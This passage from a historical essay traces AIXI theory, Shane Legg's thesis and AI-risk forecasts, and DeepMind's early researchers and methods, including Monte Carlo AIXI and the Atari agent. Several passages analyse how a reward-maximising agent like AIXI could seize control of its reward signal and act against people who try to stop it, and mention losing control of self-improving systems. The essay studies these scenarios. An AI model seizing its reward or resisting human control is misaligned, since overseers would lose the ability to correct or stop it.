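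Despite these results, AIXI still learns to predict what follows from the actions it actually takes. Hutter's result about long-run learning also still holds, given a suitably long horizon, for a standard class of environments in which no mistake is permanent. AIXI's weakness is exploration, as one of the anonymous specialists had also said. Agents like it eventually stop experimenting, and an environment can give them a false sense of security. An agent called BayesExp explores more, and on average it approaches the best possible reward whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous, which is undesirable in a powerful machine.

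Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is relative to the choice of reference machine, so it can be called the best possible agent only by the standard of a particular machine. Claims about its behaviour need the same qualification, because an AIXI that would take control of its reward signal with one prior may do nothing with another. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but found that the method gives no answer.

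Yudkowsky's argument against Goertzel does not depend on such a definition. He needed only one example of an extremely capable machine that would still be unsafe after behaving well in training. AIXI with one reasonable reference machine is such an example, provided that it explores enough to learn what the button does. The objection is more serious for anyone who uses AIXI to predict how every very intelligent machine will behave, since two AIXIs with different reference machines may act differently even after the same experience.

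## Shane Legg's thesis and his warnings about risk, 2008 to 2011

Legg defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano on 17 June 2008. It already treated as a central question how far a theorem about AIXI applies to machines that people could build. His mathematical answer was discouraging, because no simple program can come close to AIXI's generality, and beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a given program is as general as it is. He still ended the thesis by arguing that superintelligent machines might arrive by another route and that people should start preparing for them. By the end of 2011 he had added dates and probabilities to this warning.

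### What the thesis contains

In chapter 1, Legg reviews theories and tests of intelligence for people, animals and machines, because he thought AI researchers rarely asked what intelligence was. Chapter 2 is a less technical introduction to AIXI. In chapter 3, he sorts the standard classes of environments and identifies those in which agents like AIXI learn to behave optimally.

Chapter 4 presents the universal intelligence measure and answers its critics. The most common complaint was that the measure was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that it was obviously right and everybody already knew it. Legg writes that he and Hutter even chased one critic out of a conference centre and down the street, but could never get anyone to explain why it was wrong.

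Chapter 5 covers the limits of computable programs, and chapter 6 presents a modest practical method that began as an attempt to scale AIXI down. The method is a form of temporal difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimate of future reward by comparing it with what happens next. Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 10. It moves, receives 1, and then expects 12 more. The first estimate now looks too low by 3, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises it to 10.3.

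Programmers usually tune the learning rate by hand. Hutter had derived an equation that sets it automatically, and Legg checked the derivation and ran the experiments. The new rule did better than the standard one in every setting he tried, but it bore little resemblance to AIXI.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

In chapter 5 Legg asked whether a program that a computer can run could be both simple and nearly as general as AIXI. He studied only prediction, reasoning that an agent has to predict rewards before it can pursue them. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each bit before it appears. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

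Every predictor fails on some sequence. One example is the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The program that prints this sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions that reverse its guesses. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence that a 1,050-bit program can print. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and one that can learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself be about $n$ bits long.

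Predictors of roughly that length do exist. Some programs of up to $n$ bits print forever, while others get stuck. A predictor whose code contains the exact number that print forever can run all the programs side by side, wait until that many have printed enough, and follow one whose output matches the sequence so far. The number takes only about $n$ bits to write down, but no general method can calculate it.

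Legg's second theorem shows why mathematicians can't get around this by searching for a good predictor. Suppose somebody proved that a particular program can learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate. A search program could find that proof by checking all possible proofs in order, and then print the predictor. The search program would need to contain the rules of proof, which might take 1,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes a few dozen more. It would describe the predictor in fewer than 1,100 bits, but the first theorem requires about a million. So no such proof exists, if the rules of proof are consistent. Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of machine and rules.

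Legg concluded that no elegant theory of very general, computable prediction is possible, and that work on such prediction programs must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will derive a practical machine directly from AIXI.

It is a much weaker reason to doubt that general machines are possible, because the sequences that cause the trouble take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. For the 100th bit this allows about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take a computer running at $10^{18}$ steps a second 40,000 years. The short predictor is useless in practice because it is even slower than the programs it imitates. Engineers lacked an efficient way to predict sequences that take a reasonable amount of computation to produce,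 and the two theorems do not rule one out.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Legg had tried a similar argument against Friendly AI in about 2006, when he published a sketch of a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly. The proof failed. In *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Artir (2016) suggests that someone might repair it along the lines of chapter 5. Artir reasons that if no one can prove that a very powerful design works, the first superintelligence will probably come from tinkering, and its builders will have no proof of its safety either.

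A commenter pointed out a gap in this argument. Researchers could try to prove a machine safe without first proving it powerful, by showing that if it is powerful, it will do no harm. Legg's theorem is about proofs that a machine is powerful, so it doesn't rule out conditional proofs like this. The commenter also doubted that safety requires a proof at all, since nobody has proved that a laptop won't burst into flames, and people are still justified in using laptops with confidence.

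### A wire and an axon

Chapter 7 has no theorems. Legg observes that superintelligence was almost a taboo subject among researchers, partly because earlier predictions had embarrassed the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Legg made no such prediction in the thesis. He wanted only to show that nobody could dismiss the possibility of superintelligence.

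Legg first argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent machine possible. He compared an axon, the fibre that carries signals away from a nerve cell, with a wire on a 2008 microchip.

| | Axon | Wire on a chip | Advantage of the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | about 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | 75 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 4 million times faster |
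| Signals per second | a few hundred at most | 4 billion | about 20 million times more |

Legg gives the wire's signal speed as the speed of light in a vacuum, but signals on a real chip travel more slowly. Even at a hundredth of the speed of light, they would be 40,000 times faster than signals in an axon. He cautiously concluded that someone could probably improve on axons by at least a few orders of magnitude.

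Machines can also be much larger than brains. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts because an animal has to carry and feed it. A large supercomputer used 10 megawatts, enough for 400,000 brains. Machines could copy knowledge from one another instead of teaching it. Legg said that none of this shows that people know how to build such a machine.

### Three routes to an intelligent machine

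The route closest to Legg's own work was to scale AIXI down. Attempts so far had achieved little. One program, which looked eight cycles ahead, had learned simple strategies for games in which two players have two moves each. Legg thought a breakthrough was possible but saw no way to estimate when it might come.

Another route was to simulate a brain. Legg argued that a builder would not have to understand how thought arises, because a simulation with the right parts and connections should behave as the brain does. The builder could also leave out much of the brain, including the parts that control breathing and hunger. The essential part was the neocortex, the outer layer that handles vision, language and planning. It has nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets to swap the regions that received signals from the eyes and ears, each region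 learned to process its new input. He took this as a hint that one learning method might account for much of human intelligence.

His estimate of the necessary computing power was simple. The human cortex has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a cell can fire about 100 times a second. If each signal at a synapse counts as one operation, the total is

$$10^{14} \times 100 = 10^{16} \text{ operations a second.}$$

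The fastest computer of 2008 performed $10^{15}$ operations per second. Legg knew that the estimate was crude, and that researchers who studied the chemistry of nerve cells tended to think it much too low. He wrote that if it were a hundred times too low, a fast enough computer would be ten years away. It took fourteen years, until the American supercomputer Frontier passed $10^{18}$ in 2022.

The last route was artificial evolution, in which a program breeds better agents by selecting the best of each generation. Natural evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to multicellular animals, but engineers could skip this stage by giving the agents virtual bodies. They could also select directly for intelligence, which natural evolution never did. Legg suggested using the universal intelligence measure for this, starting with trivial problems and gradually adding harder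 ones. A drawback he did not mention is that the measure ignores what the rewards stand for, so it would select for ability alone.

None of the three routes led to large language models, which came much closer to general ability than anything that existed in 2008. Engineers developed them largely by experiment, as Legg had expected of very general predictors, although his theorems are not the reason they worked that way.

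### The case for preparing early

Legg reasoned that a superintelligent machine would have immense consequences for humanity, so even a small probability of building one soon would justify serious thought. By itself this argument is too easy, because it applies to any imaginable catastrophe. His better argument is that societies work out moral questions slowly, and usually after a technology has caused trouble. People debated racial and sexual equality for centuries, and some still reject it. If people don't think about intelligent machines until they are obviously close, there will not be enough time.

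Legg also expected events to move quickly after the first convincing demonstration, because somebody would soon build a larger version. He quoted I. J. Good, the British statistician who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. The result could be unprecedented wealth or, in his words, "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" for the safe development of powerful AI. He was impressed by the speakers at its 2007 conference, who included Google research director Peter Norvig and MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. He reported that the institute listed a work by Hutter among its core readings because AIXI was the only comprehensive mathematical theory of superintelligence. Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was studying whether the theory could help with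 safety. Legg also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal, which academic readers would have taken as a reservation.

The institute's Canadian branch reportedly awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for the thesis. The evidence comes from the introduction to a 2011 email interview, which mentions the prize right after the thesis but gives no date or reason for the award. No announcement by the institute has surfaced.

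### The missing mechanism

Chapter 7 of Legg's thesis doesn't explain how a machine like AIXI would cause a disaster. Legg wrote that power amplifies intention, and that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. The argument about AIXI and its reward button doesn't depend on bad people owning the machine, which had been Hibbard's worry, or on the machine somehow turning out malicious, but a reader of the chapter could easily conclude that the danger lies in one of these.

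Chapter 4 contains half of that argument. Legg considers whether the reward should come from inside the agent, as pain does in humans, and answers that an agent in complete control of its rewards would give itself the maximum forever. He compares this to taking a perfect drug. But he treats it as a flaw in the mathematical framework that a separate goal system could remove by interpreting the state of the world and rewarding the agent accordingly. He does not ask what an agent would do if it started without control of its reward but could take control, or what would happen to the people who tried to stop it.

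Legg knew the rest of the argument from the 2003 exchange with Yudkowsky and from Hutter's exposition. The thesis doesn't explain why he left it out. Perhaps he was unconvinced, or thought his examiners would be. Including it would have strengthened his warning, since AIXI was the one superintelligent agent whose behaviour he could have analysed in detail.

### Backing several horses

Legg moved to London after his doctorate, and in a 2009 blog post he criticized the Singularity Institute's strategy. The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* preserves his argument. The institute hoped to produce one design and prove it correct. Legg thought that betting on a single horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", meant almost certain failure. He wanted a parent organization that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. It would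 also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team came close to success, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

This plan is sensible when it is unclear which approach will work, and it would eventually give the safety researchers a real design to study. But it leaves most of the safety work until the end, so it works only if the organization recognizes that a team is close and the team has time to spare. A talk Legg gave that autumn suggested there might be very little time.

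### The Halloween Scenario

Legg spoke to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009, at a meeting of UKH+, a group interested in future technology. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last of his 43 slides, which set out a vision of the early 2020s. It began with three assumptions:

- Desktop computers that perform $10^{15}$ operations a second are widely available.
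- Researchers have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
- Neuroscientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on general AI with a design like the brain's, and that some would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than their desktops. An algorithm that was almost as intelligent as a person when run on a desktop might suddenly become far more intelligent on a supercomputer. Legg saw this as a problem because there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

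Legg based his assumption about the brain on conversations with specialists. When he asked them whether they would understand its reward learning before 2020, they typically said it would happen well before then. He was also more hopeful about AIXI than in his thesis, because a new approximation had taught itself to play noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man.

Wood considered two responses and liked neither. He thought it would be very hard to persuade researchers to switch to Friendly AI, because they worked independently in many countries. Hoping that general AI would take longer seemed reckless to him. One of his readers thought nobody could make an AI friendly until people understood how general AI works, by which time it might be too late.

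Legg was right that many groups would pursue general AI with enormous computers before anyone had a practical theory of making it safe. He was less accurate about how they would do it. Deep neural networks succeeded, but deep belief networks fell out of use, and the most capable systems of the early 2020s learned mainly from text. Companies scaled up their models over several years and released many versions along the way, which gave outsiders some warning, and no system suddenly became superintelligent when run on a bigger computer.

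### A date for human-level AI

At the end of 2009, Legg published his annual review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). For ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the probability-weighted average, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He added that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

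Legg thought that computing power was no longer the obstacle. He expected supercomputers to reach about $10^{18}$ operations a second by 2020, and the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. The brain appeared to use a form of temporal difference learning, the family of methods that includes the rule in chapter 6 of his thesis, and he took this as a hint that the method could be part of a general AI. The cortex was harder to understand, and he did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon enough to be useful. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models, which learn to imitate their data, powerful enough to do what the cortex does. This was a good guess about the direction of the field, because large language models are generative models, and by 2019 they could write passable paragraphs.

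The blogger Al Fin (2009) was unimpressed in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. Al Fin thought that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers would not lead to it, and that computer scientists' habit of searching for the right algorithm had held the field back. Al Fin allowed that machines might find their own algorithmic route to intelligence, but expected this to take longer because there would be no working model to copy.

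Carl Shulman made a sharper criticism in the comments on Legg's post, arguing that if equally capable people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident in an eighteen-year window. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing power together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher and an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who strongly disagreed. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He expected little help from Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, but evidently would have welcomed a delay.

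### What Legg told LessWrong in 2011

In 2011 LessWrong published an interview in which Legg answered a standard set of questions about AI risk. Assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Legg said it depended on the period. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, and that technology would play a part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. People who quote these figures as his overall probability of doom leave out the question's condition that the AI was badly done. Legg thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it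 efficiently.

He nevertheless called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He thought much more money should go into reducing the risk, but he saw culture as the larger obstacle because few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also thought that greater awareness might lead companies or governments to panic secretly and start an arms race.

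Legg made less dramatic claims than Good about the speed of self-improvement. He suspected that the builders of a human-level machine would scale it up themselves before it began to improve its own design. After that, progress might be very fast, or it might stall if each gain in intelligence required far more computation than the last. He also did not think researchers could prove an AI friendly before they knew how to build one, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought some theoretical work was useful, but that an abstract analysis of a machine nobody understood would be very shaky. A reader objected that one can study a range of possible designs and check which are safe without trying to build any of them.

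On 31 December 2011 Legg repeated his forecast on his blog. The date of human-level AI had a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. One can work out the rest of the curve from these two numbers. Measured in years from the end of 2011,

$$e^{\mu - \sigma^2} = 13 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} = 16,$$

so $\sigma$ is about 0.37 and the median, $e^{\mu}$, is about 15 years. That puts half of the probability before roughly the start of 2027 and 90% before about 2036. In the interview he had reached 90% only in 2050. The two forecasts agree fairly well about the middle but not about late dates, and the interview is the more cautious of the two. It also goes some way towards meeting Shulman's complaint.

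In the same post Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and to solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things, but no single program did them all. The nearest match was DeepMind's 2022 program Gato, which used one neural network to play video games, describe pictures, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato came more than two years late and could not hear, but the forecast was quite close for one made in 2011.

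### The forecasts in late 2026

Legg hardly changed his predicted dates afterwards. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028. His most likely year, 2025, has passed. Legg, who had once predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved it (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

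Legg's forecast covered more than a single year, and 2028 is still ahead. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a much later median date of 2050, according to Lee (2026), who compared several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel used a demanding definition, which required an AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost.

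The definitions explain part of the gap. In 2009 Legg was forecasting "roughly" human-level AI, and a machine could reach that level well before it passed the panel's test. Recent experience also gives some reason to doubt the later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous eighteen months. AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated it most, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. An eighteen-month record can't settle a question about 2050, but it favours Legg's forecast over those of people who thought it absurdly early.

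His views on risk have also changed less than his job has. He is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and in September 2026 he became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. He directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. Their opening essay, as Constantin describes it, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The directors write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect these gaps to close soon. They also warn that people could lose control of future systems that improve themselves.

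Legg told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow, but not stop, its releases of the most advanced models. Legg called the idea "worth considering".

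## From Hutter's group to DeepMind: researchers and methods

Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, a year after his Halloween talk. Several people who had worked with Hutter or read drafts of Legg's thesis joined them over the next decade, and Hutter followed in 2019. Yet the program that made DeepMind well known, which learned to play Atari video games in 2013, had no universal prior and no model of its world. AIXI's influence on the company is easier to see in the people who worked there and the way they tested their programs than in the early programs.

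### Legg's route to London

Legg knew Solomonoff's theory before AIXI existed. He studied mathematics in New Zealand and in 1997 wrote a report on Solomonoff induction, parts of which he reused in his thesis. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to a biographical note for a 2009 talk. One of these companies was Webmind, Goertzel's New York start-up, which tried to build a general intelligence from many cooperating programs and ran out of money in 2001. Legg later suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title of the book Goertzel was editing with Pennachin. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but Legg and Goertzel popularized it.

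Legg returned to university in 2003 and spent about four years at IDSIA. After his doctorate, he won a Swiss postdoctoral grant and became a research associate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where researchers studied learning in brains and machines. The unit's director, Peter Dayan, had helped show in 1997 that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains signal errors in predicted reward. These signals resemble the errors used in temporal difference learning, a method Legg had worked on in his thesis.

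Hassabis had come to the same university after a career in games. He was a chess master at thirteen, helped write the hit game *Theme Park* at seventeen, and later ran a game studio, Elixir, with David Silver, a friend from Cambridge. After Elixir closed in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, also have trouble imagining new scenes.

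### Three accounts of the founding

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. He cited this as evidence that the founders of the main AI companies had worried about the technology from the start.

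In 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis instead emphasized that he had been waiting for a theory that would support work on general intelligence as Alan Turing's theory of computation supports computer science. Meeting Legg and seeing that he was working on one was the "final piece of the jigsaw". Hassabis did not mention a lecture or safety in this part of the conversation.

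Both accounts may be true. The abstract for Legg's talk on Halloween 2009 lists seven topics. The first five run from the definition of intelligence to AIXI and a computable approximation of it, the sixth is the brain, and only the last is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Someone who heard a similar talk could have remembered it as a lecture on either safety or the theory of intelligence.

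The accounts also differ on the founding date. The host who introduced Hassabis's lecture at the University of Oxford (2016) said that Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in 2009. Hassabis and Mallaby both give 2010, and the company's registration in September of that year supports them. The earlier date fits the period when Hassabis and Legg met and began to plan.

According to *Book Review*, a 2026 review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis turned to Legg partly because Silver was still exhausted by his experience at Elixir. The third founder, Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and had no background in AI research. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. Hassabis ran the company until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis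 steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

### Hutter's colleagues and Schmidhuber's students

People sometimes describe DeepMind as an offshoot of IDSIA, where researchers did two quite different kinds of work. Hutter and Legg proved theorems about ideal agents. Schmidhuber, who sat on Legg's thesis committee, led a larger group that trained neural networks, especially networks with a memory of earlier inputs. Most of the people who went from IDSIA to DeepMind in its early years were Schmidhuber's students.

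| Researcher | Before DeepMind | At DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Daan Wierstra | Doctoral research with Schmidhuber | One of the first employees; worked on the Atari agent |
| Alex Graves | Doctorate with Schmidhuber, then research in Toronto | By 2013; worked on the Atari agent |
| Tom Schaul | Doctorate with Schmidhuber, then research in New York | From about 2013; learning and exploration methods |
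| Joel Veness | Doctorate in Sydney, working with Hutter | By 2014; worked on the larger Atari study |
| Laurent Orseau | Research in Paris on agents like AIXI | By 2016; safety and theory |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate with Hutter in Canberra | 2016 to 2021; safety |
| Marcus Hutter | IDSIA, then the Australian National University from 2006 | From 2019; theory |

Legg thanked Wierstra, Schaul, Graves and Orseau in his thesis. Wierstra and Schaul belonged to a reading group that checked most of the text for typing errors and unclear explanations, so they must have known AIXI fairly well. Graves and Orseau appear only in a longer list of colleagues Legg had found helpful to talk to. The acknowledgements show that these people knew one another, but not that AIXI shaped what Wierstra, Schaul or Graves later built. All three had trained in neural networks, which DeepMind went on to use.

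### A version of AIXI that runs

The best place to look for a technical link is the approximation of AIXI that Legg described in his 2009 talk. Veness, Ng and colleagues published it in full in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Hutter and Silver were two of the five authors. The approximation replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a mixture of simple prediction trees, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching all of them.

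The agent stores its history as a string of bits, and each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. The simplest tree ignores the history and uses the overall frequencies of 0 and 1. A slightly larger tree keeps one set of counts for when the last bit was 0 and another for when it was 1. Each branch may then divide again according to the bit before that. If a tree has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in the current situation, it gives the next bit a probability of

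$$\frac{b + \frac12}{a + b + 1}$$

of being 1. After three ones and no zeros, this is 7/8.

If the trees can use at most the last two bits of history, there are five possible trees. The agent starts by giving a weight of 1/2 to the tree that uses no history and 1/8 to each of the other four, so it favors simple explanations, as AIXI does. Trees that predict well then gain weight relative to those that don't.

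Listing the trees soon becomes impractical, because a limit of five bits already allows 458,330. The agent avoids this with context-tree weighting, a data-compression method from 1995. At every branching point, the method averages two possibilities, that the tree stops there or that it divides again:

$$P = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac12\,P_0\,P_1$$

Here $P_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability that the counts at this point give to the data seen there, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the results of the same calculation on the two branches. The value at the top is the prediction of the whole mixture. A new bit changes only the points along one path, so with a limit of five bits the agent updates six points instead of 458,330 trees.

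To choose an action, the agent uses the mixture to simulate possible futures. It picks a first action, draws a random observation and reward from its predictions, picks another action, and so on for a few cycles. It repeats this many times and takes the action with the highest average reward. It also has to decide which actions deserve more simulations. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it tries the action with the highest value of

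$$\text{average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

where $T$ is the number of simulations so far, $T_a$ is the number that began with action $a$, and $C$ sets how much the agent explores. Suppose that $C$ is 1, and that after 100 simulations action A has averaged 0.6 in 90 tries and action B has averaged 0.5 in 10. A scores about 0.83 and B about 1.18, so the agent tries B next. B looks worse so far, but the agent knows much less about it.

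Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems without telling it the rules. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper once, which is certain to win. Scissors breaks even on average against random moves, and the winning paper move comes up in one round out of four, so the average gain is 0.25 a round. The agent came close to the best possible play in this game, in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and in a simplified form of poker, though it needed hundreds of thousands of cycles or more.

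Their version of Pac-Man was harder than the arcade game in that the agent could not see the whole maze. On each move it received 16 bits encoding where there were walls next to it, whether it could see a ghost or food in each direction, roughly how near the closest food was, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which is how skilled players earn many of their points.

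In late 2009, Wood reported that the agent was learning draughts and that chess would come next. These plans required the method to scale up, but its trees can represent only worlds in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, a very small part of what AIXI considers. If a door opens on the thousandth press of a button, a tree limited to the last hundred bits can't keep count of the presses.

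### Atari games without a universal prior

DeepMind presented its Atari program at a workshop in December 2013. Volodymyr Mnih and six colleagues, including Silver, Graves and Wierstra, described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program received the last four screens because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. Each was reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so the input consisted of 28,224 numbers, compared with 16 bits in the Pac-Man experiment.

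A neural network turned these numbers into an estimate of the future score for each possible joystick move. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate and sometimes made a random one. It then corrected the estimate using what happened next. The target for the estimate was

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $Q(s', a')$ is the network's estimate for move $a'$ in that situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later points count slightly less. As in other forms of temporal difference learning, the program moved its estimate part of the way towards the target. It also stored up to a million recent moves and kept training on random samples from them, so that it did not learn only from whatever was happening at the moment.

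| Step | Monte Carlo AIXI | Atari agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Short strings of bits | Four screens of pixels |
| Modelling the world | A weighted mixture of trees | No model |
| Preferring simple explanations | Built into the starting weights | No explicit preference |
| Choosing a move | Simulates many futures | Compares the network's estimates |
| Exploring | Occasional random moves | Occasional random moves |

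Both programs start without the rules and receive only observations and rewards. This framing was standard in reinforcement learning long before AIXI, and Hutter took it from that field. The DeepMind paper doesn't cite Hutter or Legg. Its learning rule, Q-learning, dates from 1989, and the main forerunner it names is TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon with a neural network in the early 1990s. The part of Legg's thesis closest to the paper is the chapter on temporal difference learning, which has little to do with AIXI.

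Context trees would also have struggled with Atari for a practical reason. A tree treats two situations as different whenever any bit it checks differs, so a small change in a picture can lead to a branch with no experience. A neural network usually gives similar estimates for similar pictures, so it can apply what it learned from one screen to thousands of others. It has no guarantee of the kind Hutter proved, but it worked on real Atari screens.

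Silver is the only person who co-authored both papers, but the search method in AlphaGo, one of DeepMind's later successes, did not come from AIXI. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves by simulating possible futures, as Monte Carlo AIXI did. Both programs took this method from computer Go, where researchers introduced it in 2006. Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had worked on it for his doctorate at the University of Alberta.

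### Many games as a test of generality

The case for AIXI's influence is much stronger for the way DeepMind measured success. In 2011 Legg and Veness built a working version of the universal intelligence measure. They avoided having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity by generating programs at random in a very simple programming language. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sample already has roughly the right weights. If $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ are the sampled programs, an agent's score is its average reward:

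$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Each program is a small environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Legg and Veness ran each one twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score about zero. They also stopped programs that ran for too long. The agents ranked roughly as expected. One that repeated whichever action had brought the best rewards so far scored lower than the versions of Q-learning, and Monte Carlo AIXI scored highest.

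The result suggests that the test measures something real, but the test and the winner came from the same theory, and most short random programs make very dull worlds. Schaul, Julian Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed a more practical alternative that year in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. They started from Legg and Hutter's definition and suggested testing agents on games sampled from a game description language. People design games to be interesting and to reward skill, qualities that random programs rarely have.

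In 2013 Marc Bellemare, Veness and two colleagues published *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which introduced a tool that lets a learning program play 55 Atari games through the same interface. They wanted researchers to adjust their methods on five games and test them on the other fifty, to prevent anyone from hand-tuning a program for each game. The paper opens with the goal of general competence across many tasks and cites Hutter and Legg for theories of it. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used the tool for their 2013 experiments.

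Their program beat earlier methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. (*Book Review* says that by then it had mastered the whole Atari collection, which overstates its success and dates it too early.) In 2015 a larger DeepMind team, including Legg and Veness, published results for 49 games in *Nature*. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. This paper does cite Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*, in the sentence that describes a single algorithm for many different tasks as a central goal of general AI.

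DeepMind trained a new network for each Atari game, so it never had one program that could play them all. Legg and Hutter's measure also starts the agent with an empty history in every environment, so it scores the agent's design rather than what the agent has carried over from earlier tasks. The two tests differ mainly in their choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, while the Atari test uses a few dozen games made for people and counts them equally.

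Hassabis also had his own reasons for using games. He told the podcast that they are easy to run in large numbers, have clear scores and allow comparison with strong human players. DeepMind could also hire engineers he knew from the games industry. His interest in generality went back to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He remembered being more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak several languages and ride a bicycle, than by a machine that couldn't even play noughts and crosses. Legg and Hutter later gave Deep Blue a very low score for much the same reason. The published citations show that their theory helped DeepMind's researchers justify testing on many games, but Hassabis would probably have wanted such tests anyway.

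### What came from brains and neural networks

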